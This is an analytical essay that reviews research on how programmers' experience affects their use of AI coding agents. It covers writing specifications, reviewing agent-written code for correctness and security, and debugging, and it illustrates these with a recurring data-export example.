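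Differences in how the studies define experience may matter more. An engineer who has written private code for fifteen years, but who joined Microsoft and opened a GitHub account only last year, would be highly experienced by Sarkar's definition. Cui et al. would put the same engineer in the newer half by time at the company, Daniotti et al. would class them as a newcomer to GitHub, and Demirer et al. would probably place them among the least active. If AI helped this engineer a great deal, that would count as a benefit to the less experienced in three of the four studies.

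The studies also count different kinds of output, and none of their main measures is the quality of the finished software. A junior who submits twice as many pull requests shows a 100% gain even if every one needs heavy correction, while a senior who uses the time saved to review colleagues' work more carefully shows no gain in commits. Cui and colleagues did check for declining quality. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of the work, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

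Small studies and aggregate data also differ in who decides when to use AI. Alex Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that this probably explains why small studies tend to find larger gains for less skilled workers, while aggregate data tend to show larger gains for more skilled ones. Outside experiments, people choose whether to adopt AI, for reasons that may correlate with skill or experience. Adoption alone can't explain the GitHub result, because newcomers there used AI more than veterans did. But veterans may be better at choosing which tasks to give it, and they can't use that judgment in an experiment with one fixed task. They don't always judge well, though. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

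Surveys seem to contradict the GitHub data on who uses AI most. *Senior Developers Trump Juniors In AI Use* (Mousicos, 2025) describes a survey of 791 developers by the cloud software company Fastly. Nearly a third of those with at least ten years' experience said AI generated more than half of the code they shipped, compared with 13% of those with less than two years. Seniors were also more likely to say that AI made them faster (59% against 49%) and to spend time correcting its code.

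These answers come from a vendor's questionnaire, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the web server experiment, participants estimated an average productivity gain of 35% from Copilot, well below the measured gain. Juniors may also be less sure than seniors how much of their code ends up in the released product.

Both sets of figures could be right, because Fastly asked how many people have AI write more than half their code, while Daniotti et al. estimated the average share that AI writes. Suppose AI writes 40% of every junior's code, 60% of the code for a third of seniors, and 10% for the other seniors. Then a third of seniors and no juniors have AI write more than half their code, but the average share is 27% for seniors and 40% for juniors.

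## Specifying what the agent should build

Counts of commits and pull requests can't explain why an experienced engineer might direct an agent better. One common explanation is that experienced engineers write better specifications. It rests on three premises:

1. An agent fills every gap in a request with a guess.
2. The harmful gaps are the ones the requester didn't know were there.
3. Building systems by hand teaches people where such gaps are.

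If all three hold, people who learned to program without AI should give agents better instructions, because they have built more by hand. But an agent might guess well, or ask instead. A sales manager might know about a gap that engineers don't. People might also learn about the gaps from a course or a checklist.

### "Let users export their data"

Suppose a company runs a website where sales teams keep shared lists of their clients, and users want to download copies. A beginner might tell an agent to add a button that lets users export their data as a spreadsheet. The agent adds the button, the beginner tries it on an account with thirty clients, and a correct file downloads.

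An experienced engineer might ask for the same button and add four rules, each with a test:

| Gap | What the agent might guess | What the engineer specifies | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | "Their data" means the whole team's list | Include only clients this user may see | Hide a client from the user; fail if it appears in the file |
| Size limits | Build the file while the browser waits | Above 10,000 rows, build it in the background and email a link | Export 500,000 rows; fail if the page freezes or a row is missing |
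| Deleted records | Copy every row in the database | Leave out deleted clients | Delete a client, then export; fail if it appears in the file |
| Failure halfway | Offer whatever the server has written so far | Offer the file only when it is complete | Stop the server halfway; fail if the user can download anything |

When a user deletes a record, many systems only mark it as deleted at first, so that someone can restore it later. A carelessly written export copies these records along with the rest. An export that fails halfway may do the most damage, since a customer could download half a list, assume it was complete, and close the account. The beginner's trial wouldn't reveal either problem.

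As with the password reset, a good agent may well handle the familiar problems here, permissions and large files, without being asked. But it can't work out whether a salesperson who is about to leave may take the client list, because the company has to decide that.

### Guessing and asking

Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the model met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 71% for requirements about format, but 23% for those that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning about bad weather. Requirements about deleted records and interrupted exports are also conditional. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because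 the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the tasks involved writing software.

Agents can now also ask questions before they start. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested how much this helps on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, which answered from a full list of requirements. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models in the test:

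| What the agent had | Tasks that passed every test | Individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 38% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 83% |
| The full requirements from the start | 75% | 93% |

The 6% exaggerates the harm of guessing. An agent failed a whole task if it failed a single test, and the tests depended on details such as input and output formats, which an agent could easily get wrong without being careless. Still, agents clearly recovered much of the missing information by asking questions, but not all of it. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of tasks after asking. Depending on the model, agents stopped asking after fully uncovering an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

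When the agent asks questions, the requester no longer has to foresee every gap, which weakens the argument from specification. If the agent asks a beginner about deleted clients, the beginner learns that there is a decision to make. But a real beginner may not know every answer, as the simulated client did. Someone who doesn't know that deleted clients stay in the database might reply "export everything" and still get the bad result.

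Agents also ask questions that are irrelevant to the task or already answered in the request. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for identifying the questions whose answers would change the program. The method identified these questions better than Claude Code did on a set of programming problems.

### Gaps that requesters miss

Beginners often leave necessary facts out of their prompts even when the evidence is in front of them. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the prompts of 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a few inputs with their correct outputs and described in English what the program should do, and an early OpenAI coding model then wrote it. One student explained how to total a grocery bill by multiplying prices by quantities, adding them up and applying sales tax. The program failed its tests until the student also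 said to round the total to two decimal places.

Experienced teachers listed the facts, usually three to six, that a good description of each problem would contain, and checked 303 sequences of attempts against the lists. The program passed 86% of the time when the final prompt contained every fact and 40% when at least one was missing.

Students and teachers often blamed poor technical vocabulary for such failures. Lucchetti and colleagues tested this by replacing the students' loose terms with standard ones, but this didn't reliably improve the results. A few wrong words, such as "print" for "return", did harm because they changed what the prompt meant. But many students who were stuck kept rewording what they had already said. Students whose new prompt produced a failure they had already seen eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest.

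These students had failing tests to show them that something was wrong. People with more training also miss gaps when nothing draws attention to them. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) recruited 72 people who had taken courses in writing requirements. Each used ChatGPT to write a short Python program, such as one that suggests meeting times. A third started prompting right away. Another third first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and conditions for accepting the result. The last third had a fuller template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, which unusual cases could arise, and how to choose between equally valid results.

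Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%. Differences in self-rated Python skill did not explain the improvement. People without the fuller template also overestimated the correctness of their programs by about 23 percentage points, which suggests that they didn't know what they had left out. But some of the failures may have come from reasonable readings of a vague task, because the hidden tests partly enforced rules missing from the task description.

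### Does building software teach people to see the gaps?

The best evidence that programming knowledge helps people instruct an agent comes from *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026). In the study, 100 university students in Zurich took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept. They also used an agent to copy or extend three small web apps, including a meal planner. They could write prompts and try out the result, but could not see the code.

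Students' scores in computer science (r = .39) and writing (r = .29) both predicted how good their apps were. The correlation r is 0 when two scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. The apps scored 45 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 19. A student one standard deviation above average in computer science would typically score about 7 points above average on the apps (0.39 × 19), and a student equally far above average in writing would score 5 to 6 points above. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the student who knew more computer science in a random pair would build the better apps about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Computer science and writing scores together account for 21% of the variation in app scores, so most of the difference between students came from something else.

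People who reason well do well on most tests, which could explain part of the link. After adjusting for general reasoning, Thorgeirsson and colleagues still found a correlation for computer science (.28), but the correlation for writing fell to .19 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .066).

This supports the idea that programming knowledge is useful even to someone who can't see the code, perhaps because it helps people break a program into parts. But it is weak evidence about engineers whose careers began before LLMs. The computer science test covered basic concepts, following a short program step by step, and filling in missing lines, all of which a student could have learned with an AI assistant. People who used LLMs more often tended to make slightly worse apps (r = −.26), but that may be because weaker writers use LLMs more.

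The students also had a finished app to explore, and the system told them if they had overlooked a feature. They had to describe something they could see, whereas the engineer in the export example had to think of something nobody had mentioned. Years of building software might matter more for the engineer's task, but this experiment couldn't show it.

Older research on interviewing clients found no benefit from years of building software. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024) ran 12 experiments in which 124 students and professionals interviewed a researcher playing the client, then wrote down what the system should do. For a battery-recycling plant, which few participants knew anything about, no kind of experience helped. For a text-messaging app, interviewing experience helped a great deal, but software development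 experience made no difference.

Only 36 people did the messaging task, and only one had at least five years' interviewing experience. The scoring also left out business rules and requirements such as speed and security, so an engineer who asked about size limits would probably have earned no credit. Building software may well teach people what goes wrong inside it without teaching them what a client needs.

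People who do the client's work may know those needs better than any engineer. In the export example, a sales manager would be more likely to think of the departing salesperson. That may be one reason people outside software did almost as well as software workers in the Claude Code sessions. As agents get better at standard precautions, more of the remaining gaps will concern the business, which should favor domain experts. An engineer is still useful when a business decision depends on a technical fact. The sales manager can decide what to do about deleted clients, but only after someone, or the agent, has pointed out that they are still in the database.

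### How professionals plan and delegate

Many professionals put a lot of work into telling an agent what to do. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. Eleven of the 13 were working on new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written.

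One developer wanted users to be able to score highlighted passages of text by hovering over them and pressing a key from 1 to 4. The developer specified where the score should appear, which part of the screen to ignore for now, and that saving should store the new scores. The developer also pointed the agent to existing code, broke the work into three steps, and ended the prompt with "Please do just step 1 now." Other developers also worked in small pieces. The two longest plans had 70 and 71 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt.

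Working this way makes foresight less important, because a developer who notices a gap after one step can fix it in the next. Someone who hands over a whole brief and returns hours later has to find the gaps beforehand or rely on the agent to ask about them. Agents can also do worse when they ask late. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna keep questioning the client while it coded, it passed 26% of tasks, compared with 49% when it asked everything first. Another inexpensive model fell from 39% to 13%.

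Agents can draft the plan too, but developers disagreed about how well they do it. In a survey Huang and colleagues ran between August and October 2025, 13 of the respondents who brought up high-level planning considered agents suitable for it and 23 did not. On following a well-defined plan, 28 said agents were good at it and 2 disagreed. For business logic and work that needs domain knowledge, 2 considered agents suitable and 15 considered them unsuitable. Agents have improved a great deal since the survey, but a person who approves an agent's plan still has to notice what it leaves out, which takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

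Huang and colleagues found that experienced developers specify carefully, and 65 of the survey respondents credited their own expertise for using agents well. But the researchers observed no beginners and didn't measure whether detailed plans led to better software. Beginners might do as well if someone told them to plan the same way.

### Teaching specification directly

Experience may not be enough to make people specify well. In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 developers at the consulting firm Accenture to write prompts for short programming tasks. The developers averaged 9.6 years' experience, so most probably trained before LLMs. An LLM scored the prompts out of 100, and they averaged 80 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints and 53 for saying how the program should handle errors. Perhaps the developers saw no need for such detail in small exercises.

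The same developers then spent an hour with a tool that asked questions about the weak points in their prompts. On new tasks, without the tool, they scored 66 on constraints and 69 on errors. The experiment had no control group, the tool coached people on the same qualities that were scored, and nobody checked whether the prompts produced better programs.

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that beginners can learn to state requirements. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2024) assigned 30 people new to prompting to one of two kinds of training. One group practiced stating requirements and got automatic feedback on what was missing or wrong. The other had ordinary training in prompt writing. The first group's scores improved by 20% and the second's by 1%.

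Engineers may have first learned about half-finished exports by building systems that produced them, but others can learn about them from a checklist. A company can include interrupted jobs and deleted records, and a newcomer or an agent can go through the checklist for every new feature. A general checklist will still miss facts peculiar to one company, such as an old billing program that reads the same client list every night. People who have worked on the system are the most likely to know about that program, whether they learned to code in 2014 or 2024.

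## Judging code that one did not write

Even with a good specification, an agent may return bad code, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. That decision combines three judgments:

1. Does the code run and do its job when someone tries it?
2. Is it correct and secure in cases nobody tried?
3. Will people be able to change it safely in a year?

Suppose an agent has built the export button for the client lists. Anyone can make the first judgment by clicking the button and opening the file. A reviewer might make the second by changing the team number in the web address to see whether another team's clients download. The third concerns code that works today. The site already has code that decides which clients each user may see, and the agent has written a second copy for the export. Eight months later, the company stops temporary staff from seeing its largest clients. An engineer updates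 the original code without knowing about the copy, so temporary staff can still export the full list.

A mistake in the first judgment usually shows up within minutes, but one in the third may take months to appear. If people learn to judge code by seeing what goes wrong with it, experience should matter most for the third judgment.

### What a veteran corrected

Birgitta Böckeler, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks and has programmed for more than 20 years, lists her corrections to agents' work in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025). She had used agents for several months, almost always on existing codebases. She sorts the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would have spread if she had not corrected them.

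The least harmful mistakes only wasted her time. The code didn't work, or the agent pursued a wrong explanation for an error. Experience helped her correct the agent quickly or recognize early that she should start over. But these failures were obvious, and most would never have reached the shared codebase.

Other mistakes would have caused trouble for Böckeler's team within the same round of work. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much. In another case, it tried to move a whole user interface to new technology at once, when converting one part first would have shown whether the technology was suitable. Böckeler caught such mistakes because she had seen their consequences on many earlier teams, but noticing that an agent had misunderstood a requirement took only attention.

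The most far-reaching mistakes made the code harder to change later. Agents rebuilt components that already existed and wrote redundant tests, so one later change could make several tests fail. One agent built an elaborate component for displaying any kind of data when the project needed something much simpler. Such problems may surface only after weeks or months, and Böckeler reports that her long experience mattered most with these mistakes.

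This fits the idea that experience matters more when feedback is slow, but it is one veteran's assessment of her own expertise, based on agents from early 2025. None of her examples is a security hole, so the second judgment needs other evidence. She also expects that new developers, even if they work with AI, will learn about the problems that slow a team down by running into them, as she did. She worries that AI may produce mistakes faster than a team can absorb them.

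### Experience and security in the Gemini experiment

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) examined whether experienced programmers produce more secure code. They recruited developers through the freelance site Upwork and included 159 in the analysis, 53 in each of three groups. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and one used the paid version. Everyone had to write the code for registering, signing in, adding a link and deleting one on a small website where users keep a list of links. The instructions told them to pay attention to security.

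Two researchers checked the 138 solutions that worked and gave each one point for each of five protections it included, such as scrambling stored passwords and preventing attackers from entering database commands through a form. The average score was about 2 out of 5.

More experienced programmers scored higher. In the main result, each additional standard deviation of programming experience, or about 4.9 years, was associated with 23% higher odds of passing each security check (95% confidence interval 5% to 45%). For a single year, the increase would be about 4%. Another 4.9 years would raise an average score from about 2.05 points to 2.30. The paper's text also gives the increase in odds as 43%, which would still add less than half a point.

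AI access had no statistically significant effect overall (p = 0.077), but the scores leave room for one:

| Average security score (out of 5) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security background | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Some security background | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The difference between no AI and paid Gemini is nearly twice the gain associated with 4.9 years of experience, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience, but their data are also compatible with Gemini making up for several years of it on this task.

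The experiment doesn't show that experienced programmers are better at judging AI-written code. The 23% is a single estimate for all three groups, including people who had no AI output to judge. If experience helps people evaluate AI suggestions, it should make a bigger difference with Gemini than without it, but the analysis didn't test this. However, eleven Gemini users said they had used their own knowledge to check its answers.

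A background in security didn't help either, although one would expect people with that background to notice insecure code. Among people using paid Gemini, those with a security background scored lower than those without. Jost and colleagues suggest that those with the background may have been overconfident. The two groups had only 31 and 19 members, and a "background" could mean a single course, so the gap may mean little.

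Gemini seemed to help most with a well-known precaution, storing passwords securely. About 19% of solutions written with Gemini stored them insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without AI. But more than 90% of solutions in every group were open to an attack in which another website makes a signed-in user's browser send a request, such as one to delete a link. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent it.

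### Who checks more

People can also misjudge code because they don't look at it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in early 2026. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, for example, that it is useful for prototypes but often flawed.

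In the survey, the groups differed in how often they said they checked the code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only people who said they never checked were in the untrained group. Untrained people were also more likely to say they sometimes gave up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

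On another question in the same survey, however, the three groups agreed to a similar extent that they carefully tested or reviewed AI-written code before using it. A professional may take "carefully" to mean reading every line, while a beginner may take it to mean clicking through the app. More than two-thirds of the professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of the untrained group, who used it mostly for hobbies and personal projects. People have less reason to check the code for a personal project, such as a quiz for friends.

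Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how long people had used AI tools and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI. With these adjustments, being a professional no longer predicted how often people checked the code, but weekly hours of coding without AI did. Each step up the scale for those hours raised the odds of more frequent checking by 15% (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%).

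If this result holds up, current practice may matter more than when a person trained. An engineer who learned in 2010 but no longer writes code by hand might check code no more than a newcomer does. But the professionals also did far more coding without AI than the other groups, so a survey of this size can't separate the effect of being a professional from the effect of coding without AI very well. People who like reading code may also write and check more of it.

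### What GitHub records show

GitHub's records show what people did but little about how long they had been programming. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with coding agents. They divided each person's total commits by the age of their GitHub account and split the group at the median score.

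Pull requests from the less active half drew 4.5 times as many review comments, took 5.2 times as long to merge and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. The difference in comments was small in absolute terms because most pull requests drew few. For example, routine maintenance pull requests averaged 0.86 comments in the less active half and 0.13 in the more active half. The less active half also changed 1.5 times as many files at a time, which gave reviewers more to discuss.

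The less active contributors may have checked their agents' work less well before submitting it, as Asdaque and colleagues suggest. But active contributors are more likely to run the projects they contribute to, and so to get their changes accepted without much discussion. Commits per year also measure activity on GitHub rather than experience. When the researchers read the 15 most-discussed feature proposals from the less active half, they found that the agents' code often clashed with the rest of the system. One new feedback feature, for example, didn't fit the project's privacy rules. Someone who knew the codebase might have caught that before submitting, however long they had been programming.

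Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, compared core developers with other contributors across 9,427 agent-written pull requests. They defined core developers as roughly the top fifth of contributors by share of the project's pull requests written or reviewed. When the same person had assigned the work and merged the result, core developers skipped all automated checks in 11% of cases and other contributors in 19%. Core developers also more often merged changes that had passed every check (51% against 43%).

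Automated tests mainly help with the first judgment, and running them doesn't require reading the code. For the other two judgments, the researchers examined a sample of review comments. More than half of each group's comments were about how easy the code would be to understand and change. Faults in what the code did accounted for 25% of the core developers' comments and 18% of the others', and the overall mix of comments didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both groups accepted about three-quarters of agents' pull requests without changing the code themselves.

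Everyone in this study had contributed to projects before 2025, so it includes few real beginners. It counts a veteran who is new to a project as less experienced. Both studies cover only the changes that people examined or merged, and reviewers have limited time. In open-source AI projects, people typically review AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

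### Checking more and catching more

It is tempting to conclude that professionals catch more faults because they check more often. But the number they catch also depends on how well they check:

Share of faults caught = share of faulty changes checked × share of faults noticed when checking

Suppose a professional checks 90 of 100 faulty changes and a novice checks 60. If both notice half the faults in the changes they check, the professional catches 45 and the novice 30. If the novice notices only 10%, they catch 6. But if the professional skims and notices only 30%, they catch 27, fewer than a novice who notices half. Fawzy and colleagues asked only about how often people check code, and Cynthia and colleagues measured something close to that.

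The little evidence on the second factor doesn't clearly favor experience. Among the 14 engineers Bappy and colleagues observed, neither career length nor starting year reliably predicted who caught security problems. In the Gemini experiment, people with a security background didn't produce more secure code than the other participants. Both studies are too small or too indirect to rule out an advantage from experience.

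Another approach is to count repairs. If reviewers miss more faults in AI-written changes, the authors should have to fix those changes more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes such a test on a company's records. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the extra fixes probably came from authors doing more work overall. The data didn't show which change made a fix necessary, and the test covered only two weeks. A duplicated rule like the one in the export example could go unnoticed for much longer.

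### Do professionals trust plausible code?

People rely on automation too much when they misjudge what it can do, according to the research summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Experienced reviewers might avoid this mistake because they have seen plausible code fail. But they might also trust AI-generated code too much, because they have learned to save effort by trusting code that looks professional and passes its tests.

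*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment relevant to both possibilities. Participants saw four real security holes in Java programs and two possible fixes for each. They knew that both fixes passed the relevant tests, and they chose the one they thought better and explained why. The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

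Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%. Professionals more often cited good coding practices, such as sensible variable names (14% against 3%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the fixes worked, since they had passed the tests, and so concentrated on other qualities.

That did no harm here, because the researchers had checked beforehand that all the fixes worked, but it means the experiment can't show who would have caught a bad one. Faulty fixes often pass tests, and a reviewer who treats passing tests as proof would accept them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looks at agent-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems, and reports that 18.6% of those that passed the original tests failed a stricter set.

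The experiment also tested for prejudice against AI. After each choice, participants were told that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. They could then change their minds. Students dropped their chosen fix 19% of the time if they thought an AI had written it, and 6% of the time if they thought a person had. Professionals switched 7% of the time in either case, which was two switches out of 28. They may have judged the code on its merits or just been less willing to reconsider. With 14 professionals, the study can't establish much about either explanation.

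### People and automated reviewers

If AI reviewers now find more faults than people do, an experienced engineer's ability to spot bad code matters less. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models from the 5.5 generation on 90 agent-written fixes for Django, the web framework. All the fixes passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard. Each model reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code, run it and write its own tests.

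Opus, the strongest model, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% and 51%. Across all settings, the models rejected correct fixes in about 9% of reviews. When they rejected a wrong fix, they usually identified the fault that the stricter tests had exposed, so most of these rejections weren't lucky guesses.

The models may be better reviewers than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original problem report may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked, so a careful human reviewer might also have accepted them. The selected fixes were also difficult to judge, since none had failed the ordinary tests. But two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer, so they have no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

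Shen and colleagues didn't ask people to review the same fixes, but older studies suggest that people miss a great deal. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that reviewers approved. It also cites a Microsoft study in which only 15% of review comments pointed to possible defects. These figures come from ordinary work on different code, so the 54% can't be compared directly with Opus's 45%. A fair comparison would give AI reviewers, veterans and newcomers the same faulty changes and the same amount of time.

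It is easier to measure how often developers follow a reviewer's advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the length and complexity of the code more than people's suggestions did, a kind of problem Böckeler kept correcting. More than 95% of AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. The lower adoption rate could mean that AI advice is worse, but developers may also find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague.

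People may have the advantage when spotting a fault requires knowledge of the subject. The independent researcher Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short programs and ran AI reviewers on each one five times. Claude caught all five textbook programming errors every time. A second set of programs broke industry-specific rules. One swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this error in all five reviews and confidently stated the wrong rule, while Gemini caught it every time. All four AI reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule about which diagnosis can come first.

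Zietsman chose the bugs to be hard for AI, and the models date from early 2026, so the tests show only what kind of fault can go undetected. A pilot would probably notice the fuel error, and a hospital billing clerk would probably notice the diagnosis error, but an engineer who learned to program in 2005 might well miss both.

Pairing human reviewers with AI reviewers, as many companies will do, may not catch more of the serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked. The developers found extra minor problems but no extra serious ones, saved no time, and were no more confident in their conclusions.

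## Debugging code that an agent wrote

Some faults get past every reviewer, human or AI, and show up later as crashes, wrong figures or complaints. Debugging them means repeatedly observing what the program does, guessing a cause, testing the guess, and revising one's understanding of how the program works.

The expired password links took two rounds of debugging. Lengthening the time limit tested the agent's first guess, and the continuing complaints showed that the guess was wrong. The engineer then went back to observing and found evidence in the server's log that the firms' security software was the cause.

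It is easy to stop debugging once the complaints stop. But the engineer, who had assumed that only customers open links, now knows that software opens them too, and so would also check the unsubscribe links in the site's newsletters. The same security software may be unsubscribing people who never asked to be. Someone who only told the agent to fix the complaints would probably miss this.

Parts of the cycle are mechanical. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 64 changes, an agent can find the responsible change on its own in six tests, each time testing the version halfway through the remaining changes to see which half contains the fault. But this method needs an earlier version that worked, and the reset links had never worked at those two firms, so somebody had to make a good guess at the cause. Long experience could help with that, because a person who has chased many bugs has seen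 many causes, and so could knowing this particular site well.

### When nobody holds the theory of a program

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the code. Naur called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how to change it without spoiling the design.

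Naur thought that code and documents could never fully convey a programmer's understanding of a program. In one of his two cases, a team extended a compiler that another team had written. The second team had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the original team, but several of its major proposals ignored what the existing design could already do and would have ruined its simplicity. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without the original team's help, and about ten years on, their patches had made the original design useless.

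In the other case, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring factories. The company's programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

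In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running, and people notice only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to start over.

By this standard, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied is dead when it is released. More often, somebody holds part of the theory. The engineer who specified the password reset knows why each link works only once, but may not know why the agent stored the codes the way it did.

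Naur described fitting a theory to existing code as difficult, frustrating and slow. Agents weaken this part of his argument because they can read and explain a large program far faster than a person can. But the code often doesn't record why somebody made a choice, so an agent's explanation of it may be only a plausible guess. Naur's evidence was also thin, consisting of two cases from his own and others' experience.

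Naur's argument gives little direct support to the claim about pre-LLM engineers. The programmers who diagnosed faults in the factory system were good at it because they had spent years with that system, and a veteran who had just joined would have no theory of it. General experience might help indirectly. Naur thought that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on knowing typical problems and their solutions, so a veteran might form a better picture of an unfamiliar program.

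### Ten juniors and three silent faults

*From Junior to Senior*, by Feng, Yun and Wang, studied engineers who had begun their careers with AI and engineers with what the paper calls pre-AI instincts. The study took place in the summer of 2025 and involved ten seniors with at least five years' experience and ten juniors with at most one.

Five of the seniors first broke down tasks from their own work into steps and marked the steps that would be most dangerous to give to an AI. One, who described debugging a service, thought AI was most helpful for analyzing logs and most dangerous for working out what counts as normal behavior, including the rare 1% of cases. Another expected AI to miss the underlying problem at first but to be most helpful in pinpointing the cause once people had ruled out other explanations. The five then rated the candidate tasks by how well they would reveal knowledge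 that is hard to put into words, and chose debugging a web application that freezes without showing an error.

The ten juniors had 30 minutes to repair such an application using Cursor's agent. The application contained three faults, and the researchers had turned off the error messages. One fault was an effect that triggered itself endlessly. In React, a toolkit for building web pages, an effect is code that runs after the page appears and again whenever certain data changes. For example, an effect might run whenever a list of log entries changes, fetch the latest entries and save them in that list. Saving them changes the list, so the effect runs again, and the cycle repeats endlessly even though each line of code looks reasonable by itself.

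The other two faults affected how the application handled certain web addresses and how it moved between pages. Guesses are harder to test when there are several faults, because the application may still be broken after one is correctly fixed.

Five juniors fixed all three faults, taking between 13 and 26 minutes. Three others fixed two faults, one fixed one, and one fixed none. One of those who fixed two stopped after only seven minutes.

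The two juniors with the worst results both knew little about React, but one relied heavily on the agent to make changes, while the other mostly asked it about concepts and later regretted not letting it do more. A junior who already knew React knew where to look, rejected an unnecessary change and finished in 15 minutes. These are only three people, but knowing the technology seems to have mattered more to their results than how much they delegated.

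The juniors rated their ability to code without AI at 3.90 out of 5 on average before the task and 3.30 after it. Six of the ten lowered their rating, including all three who had given themselves a 5. Using the agent may have made them doubt their own skills, but so may have spending up to half an hour on a hard problem in unfamiliar code, which half of them failed to finish. The study had no group that did the task unaided, so it can't separate these explanations. Their confidence in judging AI-written code didn't fall in the same way. Three lowered their rating, four raised it and three left it unchanged.

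Five other seniors, with 8 to 26 years' experience, each reviewed the code and prompts of two juniors. One senior described a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept asking for new fixes without reading the previous ones. Three of the five wanted juniors to use ordinary tools such as logs, text search and debuggers alongside the agent. One senior found that a junior who had fixed all three faults had also made changes unrelated to them.

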